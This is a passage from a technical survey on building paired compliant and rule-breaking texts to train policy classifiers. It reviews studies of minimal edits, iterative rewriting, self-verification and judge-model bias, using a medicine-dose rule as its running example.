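### A test where the smallest edit is known

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using inputs simple enough to list in full. In one task, a language model predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there are only 1,920 possible people. In the other tasks, the model predicted from four features whether a house cost more than $1.5 million (1,600 possible houses) and whether a patient had heart disease (1,936 possible patients).

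The researchers tested seven models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. They first had each model predict an outcome for every possible input, so they knew exactly where its answer changed. They then asked the model to edit each input so that its prediction would flip, and counted the edit as valid if the model predicted the opposite in a fresh conversation. To measure the distance between the original and edited inputs, they divided the change in each feature by that feature's range and averaged the results. In the income task, adding 8 years to someone's age gives a distance of about 0.05.

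When the prompt asked for any edit that would flip the prediction, an average of 97% of edits on the income task did so, but they were far larger than necessary. The edits by o3 always flipped the prediction, but their average distance beyond the minimum needed was 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease, where 1 is the distance from one extreme of the data to the other. When o3 had to make a house expensive enough to flip the prediction, 46% of the time it returned the largest house available, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors.

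When the prompt asked for the smallest edit that would work, average validity on the income task fell to 36%, with wide differences between models. The valid edits were now very small. For o3, excess distance dropped to 0.02 or less on every task, but only about 40% of its edits were valid. Across all tasks, the models found the exact smallest edit 2.9% of the time with the open prompt and 14.9% with the strict one.

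The researchers tested several explanations for the failed edits. Weak arithmetic can't fully explain them, because o3 correctly picked the closest of four houses in all 1,000 trials. Unstable predictions don't explain much either, because when the researchers reworded the income task 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed edits failed under every wording. More likely, the models didn't work out how they themselves would answer. In 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces on house prices, the model compared distances correctly but never explicitly tried to predict its own answer. Telling it to do so raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

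Some of this should carry over to rule-breaking text, because the prompt for the dose rule includes "Change as few words as you can", the kind of instruction that produced the overly small edits. The effect also held when the distance measure changed. With a measure based on embeddings, Llama's validity on house prices still fell from 100% to 12%.

But the 36% is a poor estimate of how often a generator would fail on the dose rule. Mayne and colleagues' models had to estimate their own unstated boundary, whereas the prompt for the dose rule states that the boundary is an amount with a unit. A sentence either gives an amount or doesn't, so an edit also has little room to fall just short. A rule against "demeaning" language is closer to their tasks, since demeaning language comes in degrees and no prompt can say exactly how much is too much. The models in the study are also much less capable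 than today's, although the researchers found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance on these tasks.

### Human and machine edits of sexist and hateful posts

Sen and colleagues tested the same trade-off in 2023 on text that breaks a rule. They took human edits from two earlier projects, one on sexism and one on hate speech, and had Polyjuice, Flan-T5 and ChatGPT edit the same posts. Polyjuice, built on GPT-2, makes general changes such as adding a negation and has no instruction about the label. Flan-T5 is a small model that follows instructions, and ChatGPT at the time ran on GPT-3.5. The sexism edits all turned sexist posts into non-sexist ones, while the hate speech edits went in both directions.

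The table gives the average number of words changed and the average similarity to the source text, with sexism first and hate speech second.

| Editor | Words changed | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Polyjuice | 1.7 / 1.7 | 0.90 / 0.89 |
| Flan-T5 | 2.6 / 2.6 | 0.91 / 0.86 |
| People | 2.4 / 6.7 | 0.81 / 0.73 |
| ChatGPT | 11.6 / 14.5 | 0.67 / 0.67 |

Two of the researchers then labelled 600 of the machine edits, 100 for each model and task, without seeing the source texts. Before discussing their disagreements, they agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.67 for sexism and 0.76 for hate speech (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They found that 57% of the sexism edits and 70% of the hate speech edits had not flipped the label. ChatGPT did best, failing on 14% of its sexism edits and 42% of its hate speech edits. These figures imply that Polyjuice and Flan-T5 failed on an average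 of about 79% for sexism and 84% for hate speech.

A team can't find the failed flips by looking for small edits. On sexism, people changed slightly fewer words than Flan-T5, and the earlier project had checked the human edits and removed the invalid ones. People changed the words that determined the label, while Flan-T5 turned "Men are more willing to take risks than women" into "Men are less willing to take risks than women", which replaces one stereotype with another. Sen and colleagues largely concluded that the small models changed too little, but that doesn't explain the failures on sexism.

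Large edits can also fail to change the label. ChatGPT changed the most words in the hate speech task, but 42% of its edits there still didn't flip the label. Refusals probably explain part of this. The researchers tried to filter them out, but some stayed in the data with the label "hate", including four of the five hate speech edits that were hardest for a classifier to learn. Other edits added hostility without breaking the rule. "Corona is a filthy disease that is infecting and destroying the world" was also labelled "hate", although it insults a virus and not a group of people. This edit was very easy for a classifier to learn, perhaps because of the word "filthy", which appeared in all five of the easiest hate speech edits.

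Sen and colleagues also fine-tuned classifiers on equal amounts of data, with and without the edits, and tested them on posts from other sources. Human edits worked best for hate speech, and a mixture of human and machine edits worked best for sexism. ChatGPT's edits came close behind, while those of Polyjuice and Flan-T5 did poorly. The researchers deliberately left the failed flips in the training data with their intended labels, which put the machine edits at a disadvantage. Removing those flips first might narrow the gap.

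No later study seems to have repeated this blind check with models from 2025 or 2026. In the closest one, *Labels or Input?* (2025), people saw 200 hateful memes alongside their non-hateful rewrites and rated the rewrites highly for quality. Because they had seen the originals and were scoring qualities such as text placement, their ratings can't replace blind labels. ChatGPT's 42% is therefore best treated as a warning about hate speech, and today's generators may fail much less often.

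### Trying again until the label flips

The most direct remedy for a timid edit is to check it and send it back. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, call their version iFlip:

1. The generator rewrites the source text towards a target label.
2. A classifier labels the rewrite. If it gives the target label, the process stops.
3. Otherwise the generator receives the failed rewrite with some feedback and tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

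The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, the words that most influenced the classifier, or the generator's own written critique. The researchers tested three open models on film reviews, news topics and whether one sentence follows from another. On average, iFlip's flip rate was 79% higher than that of three earlier methods, and its embedding similarity was 5% lower.

That average combines very different results across tasks. With Llama 3.3 70B on film reviews, a single prompt for a minimal edit (the naive form of FIZLE) flipped 92% of the predictions. iFlip, using written feedback, flipped nearly all of them, and its rewrites were slightly closer to the source texts. On news topics, iFlip raised the flip rate from 42% to 90%, but similarity fell from 0.71 to 0.53. Turning a sports report into a business report probably requires changing most of its content, so there may be no small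 edit that works.

Most of the gain seems to come from repeated attempts, and less from feedback. For the smallest model, OLMo 2 7B, a single prompt flipped 31% of the news predictions, while repeated attempts without feedback flipped 74%. Adding written feedback barely changed that figure, but it raised the rate on one version of the sentence task from 51% to 64%. Stopping at the first success also helped, because further rounds sometimes undid a flip.

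All these rates are *F*<sub>model</sub>, since success means flipping the prediction of a BERT classifier. Still, adding the rewrites OLMo made with written feedback to the film-review training data raised a classifier's accuracy from 77.9% to 90.7%, compared with 92.7% for human edits. This suggests that most of the flips in that task were real changes of label.

For the dose rule, a team would replace the BERT classifier with a check against the written rule. Any automatic check will sometimes pass a failed rewrite, and each new attempt adds another chance of this error. Suppose the check wrongly passes 5% of failed rewrites, and the generator fails five times in a row on a difficult source text. If the check's errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of the five is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A team should therefore store the number of attempts with each pair, and review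 texts that needed many attempts more closely than texts that passed on the first.

### Setting a limit on how far the text may move

A loop of this kind doesn't stop the generator from rewriting too much. *Enhancing Hate Speech Classifiers through a Gradient-assisted Energy-based Counterfactual Text Generation Strategy* (Van Supranes, Peng and colleagues, 2025) adds a hard limit. Its method, GENES, uses Flan-T5 to turn harmless comments into hateful ones. It proposes one version after another and scores each on how hateful a classifier finds it and how close it stays to the source text.

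With a combined score alone, a very hateful version can rank highest even if it has nothing to do with the original. GENES therefore rejects any version whose BERTScore is below a minimum, which was 0.875 in the main experiment. BERTScore measures similarity by comparing the embeddings of individual words. Few versions pass, so GENES also shifts the model's internal state towards hateful wording while it writes.

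The researchers tried this on 300 ordinary Reddit comments. "Flipped" is the share that a classifier labelled abusive after rewriting. The last column is the share that both flipped and stayed similar. In that column, a rewrite also counts as flipped if GPT-4o-mini rated it toxic.

| Method | Flipped | Average BERTScore | Flipped and similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with five examples | 11.0% | 0.94 | 12.0% |
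| Scoring, no minimum | 83.0% | 0.86 | 22.3% |
| Scoring with a minimum | 54.0% | 0.89 | 36.0% |
| GENES (minimum and nudging) | 49.7% | 0.91 | 42.0% |

The method without a minimum flips the most labels, but its rewrites can share almost nothing with the original. For example, it turned "You could just stay in your state" into a message that someone is not welcome in America because of their race. The prompt with five examples returned the same sentence unchanged, and GENES produced "You could stay in your own state and be dumb".

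This last rewrite is close to the source text and abusive, but it isn't hate speech under a rule that requires an attack on a social group. Van Supranes and colleagues noticed that GENES often added such insults. They added 800 of its rewrites to a training set and tested the classifier on two outside collections. On AbuseEval, which consists largely of general insults, the F1 score averaged over both labels rose from 0.70 to 0.75. On LatentHate, which counts only attacks on groups, it fell from 0.68 to 0.58. When a classifier trained on LatentHate guided the rewriting instead, the score recovered to 0.65, still below the 0.68 reached without rewrites. A small edit can change the label under one rule but not another, so the check has to use the exact rule that the trained classifier will enforce.

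### Keeping the smallest edit that works

A team can also ask for several rewrites of each source text and have a program choose one. *RePair* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for systems that match images with captions. It corrects a wrong match in several ways and keeps the version whose embedding is closest to that of the uncorrected match.

Closeness alone would be a bad criterion for rule violations, because it favours rewrites that barely changed anything. The program should first discard every candidate that keeps the rule, then pick the smallest edit from the rest. If *C* is the set of candidates, the choice is

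$$x^{*} = \underset{c \,\in\, C,\; c \text{ breaks the rule}}{\arg\min} \; d_{\text{edit}}(x, c)$$

Suppose the generator returns four rewrites of "The usual dose of amoxicillin is on the label your pharmacist gave you":

| Candidate | Words changed | Breaks the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| The usual daily dose of amoxicillin is on the label your pharmacist gave you. | 1 | no |
| The usual dose of amoxicillin, 500 mg, is on the label your pharmacist gave you. | 2 | yes |
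| The usual dose of amoxicillin is 500 mg three times a day. | 7 | yes |
| Adults with a chest infection should take 500 mg of amoxicillin every eight hours for seven days. | 17 | yes |

The edit that adds "daily" is too small. The sentence sounds more precise than the source text but still gives no amount, and a program that selected only by distance would choose it. The edit about chest infections is too large. Its label is right, but it also introduces an illness, an age group and a length of treatment, and a classifier could learn to react to any of them. The length limit in the prompt would not catch it, because the sentence is only four words longer than the source text.

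The program picks the sentence with "500 mg" between commas. This sentence pairs better with the source text than the seven-word edit, which looked good on its own. With the seven-word edit, "on the label your pharmacist gave you" appears only in the compliant text, so a classifier could learn to treat any mention of a pharmacist's label as a sign of compliance. With the two-word edit, the phrase appears under both labels, and only the amount differs.

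Choosing afterwards also avoids the instruction that caused trouble for Mayne and colleagues. The team can ask for rewrites of various sizes, some of which will probably break the rule, and let the program keep the edit small. If no candidate breaks the rule, the team can ask for more or drop the source text. This method needs several rewrites and several checks for every pair. As with iFlip, each extra candidate is also another chance for the check to pass a rewrite that should fail, and the procedure favours small edits, which are the most likely to be failures.

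### The case for larger rewrites

Some researchers think minimal edits are the wrong goal, and *HaloGuard 1.0* favours realism for its harmless twins. A guard trained on texts that no user would send might handle those texts well but still fail on real requests. The argument is strongest for rules about intention, because changing two or three words usually can't turn a request for help with arson into a fire investigator's question.

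Howard and colleagues have experimental evidence for larger edits, though only for sentiment. They required their generator, a version of GPT-2, to keep the things a review mentions, such as "film" or "source material", and let it rephrase the rest. On every test set, classifiers trained on these looser rewrites matched or beat those trained on two kinds of automatic minimal edit. They also beat classifiers trained on human edits on most of the test sets from outside film reviews.

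Part of the explanation is that the automatic minimal edits often failed to flip the label. One positive review began "Unfortunately I had to rent a Dreamcast to play it" and ended with the reviewer eager to buy the game for another console. One automatic method changed "Unfortunately" to "Fortunately", which left the review positive, and the other only made the sentiment unclear. One of the looser methods kept the opening and changed the end to "can't recommend it". This edit was also small, but it changed the part of the review that determined the label. The comparison with automatic edits therefore can't separate the effect of an edit's size from the effect of whether it flipped the label. The comparison with human edits is better evidence for variety, because people had checked that those labels flipped.

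Even so, Howard and colleagues found that the rewrites needed to stay fairly close to the source texts to be useful. A larger rewrite also introduces more differences unrelated to the rule, which the classifier could learn from. In *HaloGuard 1.0*, every harmless twin has one of nine purposes, so words typical of legal or journalistic questions may be more common in examples labelled harmless. Its benchmark results don't show whether realism is worth that risk, because they measure the whole training pipeline.

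Minimal edits can be too similar to one another. If a program always chooses the shortest violation of the dose rule, many violating texts will contain an amount in milligrams between two commas, and the classifier may miss "take two of the pink ones at breakfast". A team can reduce this problem by asking for different kinds of violation, such as tablets, spoonfuls and amounts written as words, and choosing the smallest valid edit of each kind. For the dose rule, that probably gives most of the variety of larger rewrites while keeping the two texts in each pair similar. When a rule depends on what the user intends, the team will usually have to accept larger rewrites and vary the wording of both texts in each pair.

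## Having the generator justify and re-check its own labels

To repeat a rewrite until it breaks the rule, or to choose the smallest rewrite that does, a team needs a way to tell whether a text breaks the rule. The easiest checker to set up is the generator itself, since the team already runs it and has written the rule into its prompt. In self-justification, the generator explains why its own example deserves the intended label. In self-verification, the same model classifies the finished text again, in a new conversation that doesn't include the intended label.

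### Asking for the offending words

For self-justification, the team adds a few lines to the output format of the rewriting prompt:

```
QUOTE: the exact words in your rewrite that break the rule
CLAUSE: the exact words of the rule that they break
EXCEPTIONS: for each exception, why it does not apply
If you cannot fill in QUOTE and CLAUSE, write NONE as the rewrite.
```

For "The usual dose of amoxicillin is 500 mg three times a day", the generator should quote "500 mg" and cite the rule's clause "an amount with a unit". It should add that amoxicillin is not a vitamin and needs a prescription, and that the sentence doesn't describe a package. A program can then check that the clause appears in the rule, and that the quoted words appear in the rewrite but not in the source text. If the compliant source text already contained those words, they can't be what breaks the rule.

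This should prevent some of the edits that are too small to break the rule. A generator that has only added "daily" to the sentence about the pharmacist's label has no amount to quote, so it should write NONE. The line on exceptions helps with sentences such as "A box of amoxicillin contains 20 tablets", which has an amount and a unit but falls under the exception for packages. When the generator turns a violation into a compliant text, there is nothing to quote, so the team can instead ask it to list every medicine and every amount in the text and explain why the rule allows each one. Any amount left over from the violating version should then appear in the list.

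The weakness of this check is that the generator is told which label to defend. For example, it could defend the failed rewrite "The usual dose of amoxicillin is a moderate amount several times a day" by quoting "a moderate amount several times a day", naming the clause "an amount with a unit", and adding that the sentence tells the reader both how much to take and how often. The quote and the clause pass all the program's tests, and the argument reads well, but the label is wrong.

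### How far to trust the explanation

Some evidence suggests that these explanations are informative. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had three older models answer yes/no questions and explain their answers. Other models acted as judges and predicted how the original model would answer a changed version of each question. Seeing the explanation raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger judge's by about 15. People also predicted better with explanations. Explanations given after the answer helped about as much as step-by-step reasoning.

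A justification can therefore be worth reading even when the label is wrong. If the generator matches "a moderate amount" to "an amount with a unit", it is probably applying the rule too loosely. The team can then add to the rule that an amount must include a number, which might prevent the same mistake in thousands of later rewrites.

But an explanation can help people predict a model's answers even when those answers are wrong, and other studies are less favourable. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six frontier models, compared models' explanations of an error with the same models' accuracy and confidence in separate sessions. The explanations didn't always match the accuracy and confidence. The overly small edits that Mayne and colleagues collected are also unfavourable evidence, because the models had misjudged how they themselves would answer.

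A model's explanations also shift towards whatever label it has seen. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had models compare two summaries of a document, one by a language model and one by an older extraction program. They labelled each summary with its correct origin, swapped the labels, or hid them. Verdicts and explanations both moved towards the displayed labels, although the summaries stayed the same. The researchers reduced this bias by making the judging model write notes with quoted passages, then locking the notes and allowing it to score only from them. Having the model reason through a list of criteria without locking anything could strengthen the bias.

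A team can use the same order of steps, asking for the quotation before the verdict. But the generator's conversation already contains the intended label, so the team has to run the check in a separate conversation to keep the label hidden.

### Classifying the text again without the label

Self-verification takes four steps:

1. A program opens a new conversation and supplies only the finished text and the full rule, with its definitions and exceptions. It leaves out the source text, the rewriting instruction, the intended label and the justification.
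2. The model quotes any words that might break the rule and then answers "violating", "compliant" or "unclear".
3. The program compares the answer with the intended label. If they differ, it drops the pair, asks for a new rewrite or sends the text to a person.
4. The program repeats this for the other half of the pair, and runs a separate call for each other rule in the policy.

The check should leave out the source text because a model that sees both versions can guess the direction of the edit. The table shows what the check should do with five texts.

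| Finished text | Intended label | Correct label | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual dose of amoxicillin is 500 mg three times a day. | violating | violating | The model finds "500 mg" and agrees. |
| The usual dose of amoxicillin is a moderate amount several times a day. | violating | compliant | The model finds no number, so the program drops the pair. |
| A box of amoxicillin contains 20 tablets. | violating | compliant | The model applies the exception for packages, so the program drops the pair. |
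| Take 500 mg of amoxicillin three times a day and don't bother your doctor. | violating | violating | The model agrees on the dose. Only the call on discouraging visits to a doctor finds the other violation. |
| The usual dose of melatonin is 2 mg before bed. | compliant | violating | The model may agree with the wrong label. |

The generator and the checker could both mislabel the melatonin sentence. Suppose the chatbot serves users in Britain, where melatonin is a prescription medicine. In the United States, shops sell it as a supplement, so a generator trained mostly on American text might treat melatonin as outside the rule and offer the sentence as a hard negative. The same model would make the same mistake in a new conversation and confirm the label.

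Removing the intended label from the prompt is worthwhile even with capable models. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested this on marketing messages that people had labelled as compliant, drifting away from the rules, or prohibited. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 labelled 21.6% of these correctly when it didn't see the old label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included that label and presented the task as a repeat evaluation. The researchers also attached false labels to 219 messages that the older classifier had labelled correctly. GPT-4.1 got 167 of these right without seeing the false label, but switched to it on 17 of those 167 (about 10%) when it was shown. A warning to ignore earlier verdicts prevented the loss of accuracy on the 219 messages, but didn't help on a separate scoring task. Step-by-step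 reasoning didn't clearly help on either.

The re-check prompt also has to leave out the generator's justification. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as judges of answers to questions about images. On average, the models rejected 42.4% of wrong answers when given the answer alone, and 29.7% when an ordinary explanation came with it. Judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had first called "definitely incorrect" once they were given a plausible explanation. The figure was 10% for generic text that didn't argue for the answer. With explanations, the rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 percentage points on average for the eight open models and by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary ones. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers with explanations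 than without. A team can't count on having a model like these two, and it loses little by leaving the justification out of the prompt and keeping it on file for people to read.

### What a new conversation can and cannot repair

In a new conversation, the text also no longer appears to be the model's own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put identical errors, the simplest being that 1 + 1 is 3, either in a model's own answer or in the user's message. On average, 14 open models without reasoning training reached the correct answer 64.5% less often, in relative terms, when the error was in their own answer. The models could therefore correct many of these errors but didn't do so in text they appeared to have written. Reasoning models showed little or no such gap, so for them a new conversation probably matters mainly because it hides the intended label.

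Tsui had planted those errors. When the models reread their own errors, presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. If a model made a mistake because it lacked some knowledge, rereading won't supply that knowledge. More capable models may have the same problem. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites a 2026 study in which stronger models corrected a smaller share of their own errors than weaker ones, apparently because their remaining errors were harder.

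These percentages come mostly from mathematics and factual questions, and they are probably too pessimistic for the dose rule. A generator that writes "a moderate amount" usually wouldn't classify that as a specific dose. It missed one of several instructions, and a model that only has to classify the text has a good chance of catching the mistake. For a rule against demeaning language, more of the errors will come from the model's interpretation of the rule, so a fresh check will correct fewer of them.

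Mayne and colleagues checked their edits in a new conversation. This check couldn't be wrong, because the edits were meant to change the model's own answer, and the new conversation showed that answer. When a written rule determines the correct label, the model's answer is only an estimate of that label.

### How many wrong labels remain

The value of the check depends on three numbers: the share of intended labels that are wrong before the check (*e*), the share of those that the check catches (*c*), and the share of correct labels that it rejects (*r*).

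Suppose a team has 1,000 rewrites and 20% of the labels are wrong, which makes 200 wrong and 800 right. A check with *c* = 90% and *r* = 5% leaves 20 wrong labels and 760 right ones, so 20 of the remaining 780, or about 2.6%, are wrong. If the check catches only 40%, it leaves 120 wrong labels among 880, or about 13.6%. In general, a share *e*(1 − *c*) of all rewrites survives with a wrong label and a share (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*) survives with a right one, so the error after filtering is

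$$e' = \frac{e(1-c)}{e(1-c) + (1-e)(1-r)}$$

The table keeps *e* at 20% and *r* at 5% and varies only *c*.

| Wrong labels caught (*c*) | Wrong labels left | Right labels left | Error after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |
| 70% | 60 | 760 | 7.3% |
| 40% | 120 | 760 | 13.6% |
| 10% | 180 | 760 | 19.1% |
| 5% | 190 | 760 | 20.0% |

In the last row, the check rejects right and wrong labels equally often, so it discards 5% of the data without making the remaining labels more accurate. A check helps only if *c* is larger than *r*. A checker that caught errors at the rate Tsui measured for models' own mistakes would be close to useless here.

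The formula treats all correct labels as equally valuable, but the ones that a check rejects are probably not typical. "Take two of the pink ones at breakfast" states a dose without naming the medicine or using milligrams, and a checker could easily label it compliant. If the program deletes every such text, the training data loses the unusual violations that are most useful for training the small classifier. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) describes a similar problem with computer code, where the quality of filtered training data can't rise much above the ability of the system that filters it, and overly strict tests can discard useful solutions. A team with the resources should have people read the rejected texts before deleting them.

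### Why agreement does not show how good the checker is

The team never sees *c* directly. It sees how often the check agrees with the intended label, which is the denominator of the formula:

$$A = e(1-c) + (1-e)(1-r)$$

In the example above, the check that catches 90% of wrong labels agrees with 78% of all labels, and the check that catches 40% agrees with 88%. The worse check has higher agreement because every wrong label it misses counts as an agreement. The team also can't work out from 88% agreement alone how many of the surviving labels are wrong. With the better check and a better generator that gets 8% of labels wrong, agreement is also about 88%, but only 0.9% of the surviving labels are wrong instead of 13.6%.

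Results from Cai and colleagues show how misleading agreement can be. Without explanations, their judges rejected on average 42.4% of wrong answers (corresponding to *c*) and 23.3% of right answers (corresponding to *r*). With ordinary explanations, these rates fell to 29.7% and 12.6%. At those rates, if 20% of the labels were wrong, showing the justification would raise agreement from 73% to 84% but also slightly raise the error among the surviving labels, from 15.8% to 16.7%. A team that tuned its prompt for agreement would choose to show the justification. The explanations made the judges more willing to accept any answer, but on average did not clearly make them better at telling right from wrong.

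GPT-4.1 gave 65.8% of the 222 mislabelled marketing messages the same wrong label as the older, much smaller classifier, even though it had not seen that label. A model that checks its own labels could well repeat its errors more often than these two different models made the same ones.

To estimate *c*, a team needs examples whose labels it already knows to be wrong. It can create some by, for instance, marking a few unchanged source texts as "violating", then count how many the check rejects. But these errors are easy to spot, so the estimate will probably be too optimistic. To measure how many real errors get through, the team needs people to label a sample of the generator's real output.

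### Variations on the check

*Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) describes a model that checks its own synthetic answers in three stages. The model first infers the question from the answer and compares it with the original, then looks for factual or logical errors, and finally judges whether the answer is complete and correct. The program repeats each stage a chosen number of times and keeps an answer only if it passes every time.

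Repeating a check helps less if the model makes the same mistakes each time. Suppose a team runs the weaker check (*c* = 40%, *r* = 5%) three times and keeps only texts that pass all three. If the mistakes are independent, 0.6³ or about 22% of the wrong labels get through, and the error after filtering falls from 13.6% to 5.9%. The check would also reject 14% of the right labels. If the model makes the same mistakes on every run, the error stays at 13.6%. The actual error is somewhere between these two figures, but the failed edits that stayed failures under 50 wordings of Mayne and colleagues' income task suggest that a model's answers can be quite stable.

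Repetition is more useful for finding borderline texts. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) uses it to sort edits meant to change a model's answer. A program runs the model several times on the original and edited versions and computes the share of comparisons in which the answers differ. It labels an edit effective if that share is at least 60%, ineffective if it is at most 15%, and a boundary case if it is between 25% and 55%. For the dose rule, a text that the checker labels "violating" in five runs out of ten should go to a person, since the rule itself may be unclear in that case.

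A text can also pass because the model reacts to a particular phrase in the prompt. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote its own questions and answers. A question stayed in the training data only if the model gave the same answer in a fresh context, without the original reasoning, and again after rewording the question. With a small model, this filter raised the score on a broad knowledge test from 42.7% to 45.4%. The researchers note that the filter measures consistency, not correctness, so errors the model makes every time still enter the data. For rule violations, it makes more sense to reword the rule than the text, because changing "two tablets" to "a couple of tablets" might change the label. A person should confirm that the reworded rule means the same, as in the policy-writing procedure of *CoPE*.

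**Asking the opposite question.** A model that tends to answer "yes" will confirm too many violations. To catch this, the program can ask "Does this text break the rule?" and "Does this text comply with the rule?" in separate conversations. Exactly one answer should be "yes". If both are, the model is agreeing with the question, and the program should set the text aside. *Shieldstral* uses opposite questions in training. About 30% of the questions in its image data have forms such as "Is this image safe from violence?", so the classifier can't learn to link a topic with one answer.

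**Comparing answers across rules.** Checking a text against the whole policy in one call is cheaper than one call per rule, but the answers may differ. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested this with six models, 500 conversations and 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. A text that breaks any rule breaks the policy. If *Y*<sub>i</sub> is 1 when a judge finds a violation of rule *i* on its own, ½ when it is unsure and 0 when it finds none, then its verdict on the whole policy should be

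$$Y_{\text{policy}} = \max_i \, Y_i$$

The models often failed this test. Roughly 10% to 30% of verdicts were inconsistent when the judge had two rules, and 40% to 80% when it had all 57, nearly always because the judge was more lenient when it saw the full set. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but none when given all 57 rules. Forcing the judge to go through every rule in its answer reduced the inconsistency for three models and increased it for two. It also made the problem harder to see, because the overall verdict then almost always matched the verdicts on individual rules in the same response.

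The check for accidental violations of other rules should therefore use one call per rule. A team can build similar tests from pairs of rules where breaking one means breaking the other. For example, a text that breaks "do not state a specific dose of amoxicillin" must also break the dose rule. If the model finds only the amoxicillin violation, at least one of its two answers is wrong.

The wrong label on the British melatonin sentence could pass all of these variations, because a model that classifies melatonin as a supplement may do so every time. A different model might not make this mistake, and a debate among several models, as in *BARRED*, might reveal it. A simpler remedy for this error is to attach the country's list of prescription medicines to the rule.

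## Checking labels with other models, panels and programs

Checks by other models or by programs catch some errors that self-verification misses. They also make mistakes and tend to throw away good examples along with bad ones.

The simplest check is to have a judge that did not write the text read it and label it. For their evaluation data, the *Shieldstral* developers used a separate language model to check whether each label was right and whether the text could answer the fixed question paired with it, and they discarded the texts that failed. They also used different models to write and check the test set from those used for the training data. *Shieldstral* describes no comparable check for the 4.4 million generated training samples, so those labels apparently depend only on the instruction used to generate the text.

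Meisheri and colleagues also classify each rewritten text again before keeping it. A model that helped mark the offending passages would be a poor choice for this final check, because if it missed a second violation while marking them, it may well miss it again.

### Which model makes a good judge

In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters. Five open models, from Qwen2.5 7B to Llama 3 70B, rewrote texts with FIZLE and FLARE, and 15 models judged the results. The tasks were naming the topic of a news report, deciding whether a film review is positive, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For comparison, 90 native English speakers labelled samples of 45 rewrites for each generator and task.

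Some judges were the generator itself or a larger or smaller model from its family. Others were distilled models, meaning models with the generator's architecture that were trained on a stronger model's answers. The rest were independent models from other families, two of which (BERT and RoBERTa) were fine-tuned on the task. For each kind of judge, the researchers counted how often its flip rate was closest to the rate people found and how often it was furthest away. Independent judges without fine-tuning were closest 2.17 times as often as they were furthest away. The ratio was 0.83 for distilled judges and 0.54 for fine-tuned ones.

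The table shows one case, the news reports that Qwen2.5 14B rewrote with FIZLE. According to people, 84.4% of the sampled rewrites had flipped.

| Judge | Relation to the generator | F1 on ordinary news | Rewrites it counted as flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | independent | 80.5 | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | same family | 78.3 | 67.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | distilled | 82.0 | 63.8% |
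| Qwen2.5 14B | the generator itself | 82.8 | 63.2% |
| Mistral Large | independent | 79.9 | 57.4% |
| RoBERTa | independent, fine-tuned | 94.7 | 40.6% |
| BERT | independent, fine-tuned | 95.1 | 38.4% |

BERT and RoBERTa classified ordinary news best, but their results on the rewrites were the furthest from people's. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on the same data set biased them. That would fit Kaushik and colleagues' finding that classifiers trained on original film reviews did worse on edited ones. A fine-tuned judge has learned which words go with which topic, and a rewrite keeps many of those words. Using a model other than the generator doesn't guarantee better labels either, since Mistral Large's results were further from people's than the generator's were.

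Even the best judges differed from people by an average of 22.78 percentage points. Human error may explain part of that gap. Two people labelling the same rewrite agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.55). On the sentence task, people counted every sampled rewrite from every generator as flipped, while no judge came near 100%. The researchers think inserted keywords may have misled people. One rewrite turned a baseball report into business news by having the pitcher Randy Johnson strike out "14 deals" in "8 1/3 quarters". A reader who has never heard of Johnson might accept that as business, and the correct label is hard to determine.

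The study also compares rates, not individual labels. If a judge and a person each count 60 of 100 rewrites as flipped, they could agree on as few as 20 of the 100. A team therefore can't use the rates to work out how many wrong labels a judge would let through.

For each judge, the researchers fine-tuned a new BERT model on 500 original texts plus rewrites labelled by that judge. Accuracy on ordinary news rose from 76.6% to between 77% and 88%, depending on the generator and judge. But judges whose flip rates were closer to people's did not reliably produce better classifiers. The correlation was 0.41 on news and weak on the other two tasks. On the news rewrites that people had labelled, none of these classifiers did better than one trained without rewrites.

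None of the three tasks involves a written rule, and the judges saw only the names of the labels, such as "sports" and "business". A judge for the dose rule would also see the definition of a specific dose and the exceptions, so its labels should be closer to a careful reader's. A rule against demeaning language leaves most of the definition to judgement, so a gap like the one on sentiment would be less surprising. For both rules, a model's reported accuracy on ordinary texts is a bad guide to how well it will judge rewrites. A better test is to collect rewrites that people have identified as failures and count how many the candidate judge rejects.

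### Mistakes that different models share

On the film reviews rewritten with FIZLE, every judge model counted more flips than people did, by 15 to 43 points, whatever its relation to the generator. If the people were right, models from four or five developers all made the same kind of mistake, and asking more models would not have helped.

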